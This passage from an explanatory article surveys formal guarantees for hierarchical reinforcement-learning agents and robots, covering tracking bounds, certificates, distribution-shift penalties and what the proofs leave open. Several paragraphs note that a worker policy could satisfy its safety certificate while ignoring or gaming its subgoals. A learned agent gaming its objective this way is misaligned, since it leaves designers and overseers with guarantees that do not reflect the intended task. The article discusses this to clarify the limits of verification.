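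The predictions were more than 20 times too high in every row except the first, though Delgrange and colleagues describe them as close to the observed values. The workers transferred to larger grids to some extent, and a non-hierarchical agent struggled to reach the target even with nine rooms.

The manager's choices also affect where workers enter a room, so a worker may start from states that were rare in its training. Delgrange and colleagues' guarantee for the whole system includes a penalty for this, which is the largest ratio between an entry state's probabilities in training and in use, raised to the power of the number of states. With a ratio of 1.1 and 400 states, the penalty is more than 10¹⁶. Neary and colleagues avoid this problem by requiring each worker to succeed from every entry state, a condition that is harder to verify.

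### Newer methods and the scale of real robots

*Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) trains a controller and its certificate together for continuous-time systems. When the two are not trained together, engineers may have to retrain a controller repeatedly without knowing what would make it certifiable. If a trained policy fails a check, some of the tools in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026) can list the unsafe regions. A designer could use that list to restrict the subgoals a manager may set.

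In *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a learned backup policy restricts the main policy's actions so that the system always stays within a set of safe states. The main policy is provably the best of those the backup can certify. But a worker could meet this safety requirement while ignoring its subgoals.

Proofs for learned hierarchies are still far from covering practical robots. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026), a survey, calls methods for hierarchical and multi-agent policies "far less explored" than methods for single agents. It also reports that robot policies increasingly use large, complex networks, and predicts that researchers will accept weaker guarantees in exchange for methods that can handle them. The agent with a proved 33 per cent success rate has a state of two numbers, whereas the robot policies in the previous section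 act on camera images.

### What the proofs leave open

A tracking bound guarantees that the machine will stay within a certain distance of its plan, but the plan may be wrong. If the planner's map puts a charging station behind the wrong door, a robot will stay within 0.2 metres of the planned path to that door.

The robot can also do harm without violating the bound. For example, it could knock over a vase that stands 0.1 metres from the planned path. To prevent this, the planner would have to include the vase in its constraints and leave enough room around it.

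A certificate for reaching a goal gives the worker even more freedom. The worker may take any route that avoids the listed unsafe states, and the certificates used by Žikelić and colleagues set no deadline. Subgoal gaming is still possible if the goal region omits part of the manager's objective.

Finally, all these proofs apply to a model, which may not match the real machine. If a wet floor increases the tracking error from 0.2 to 0.3 metres, a robot following a plan at +0.8 metres can end up at +1.1 metres, outside the corridor. *VeRecycle* (2025) presents a method for recovering guarantees from an existing certificate after a system changes, and illustrates it on a system whose state is two numbers.
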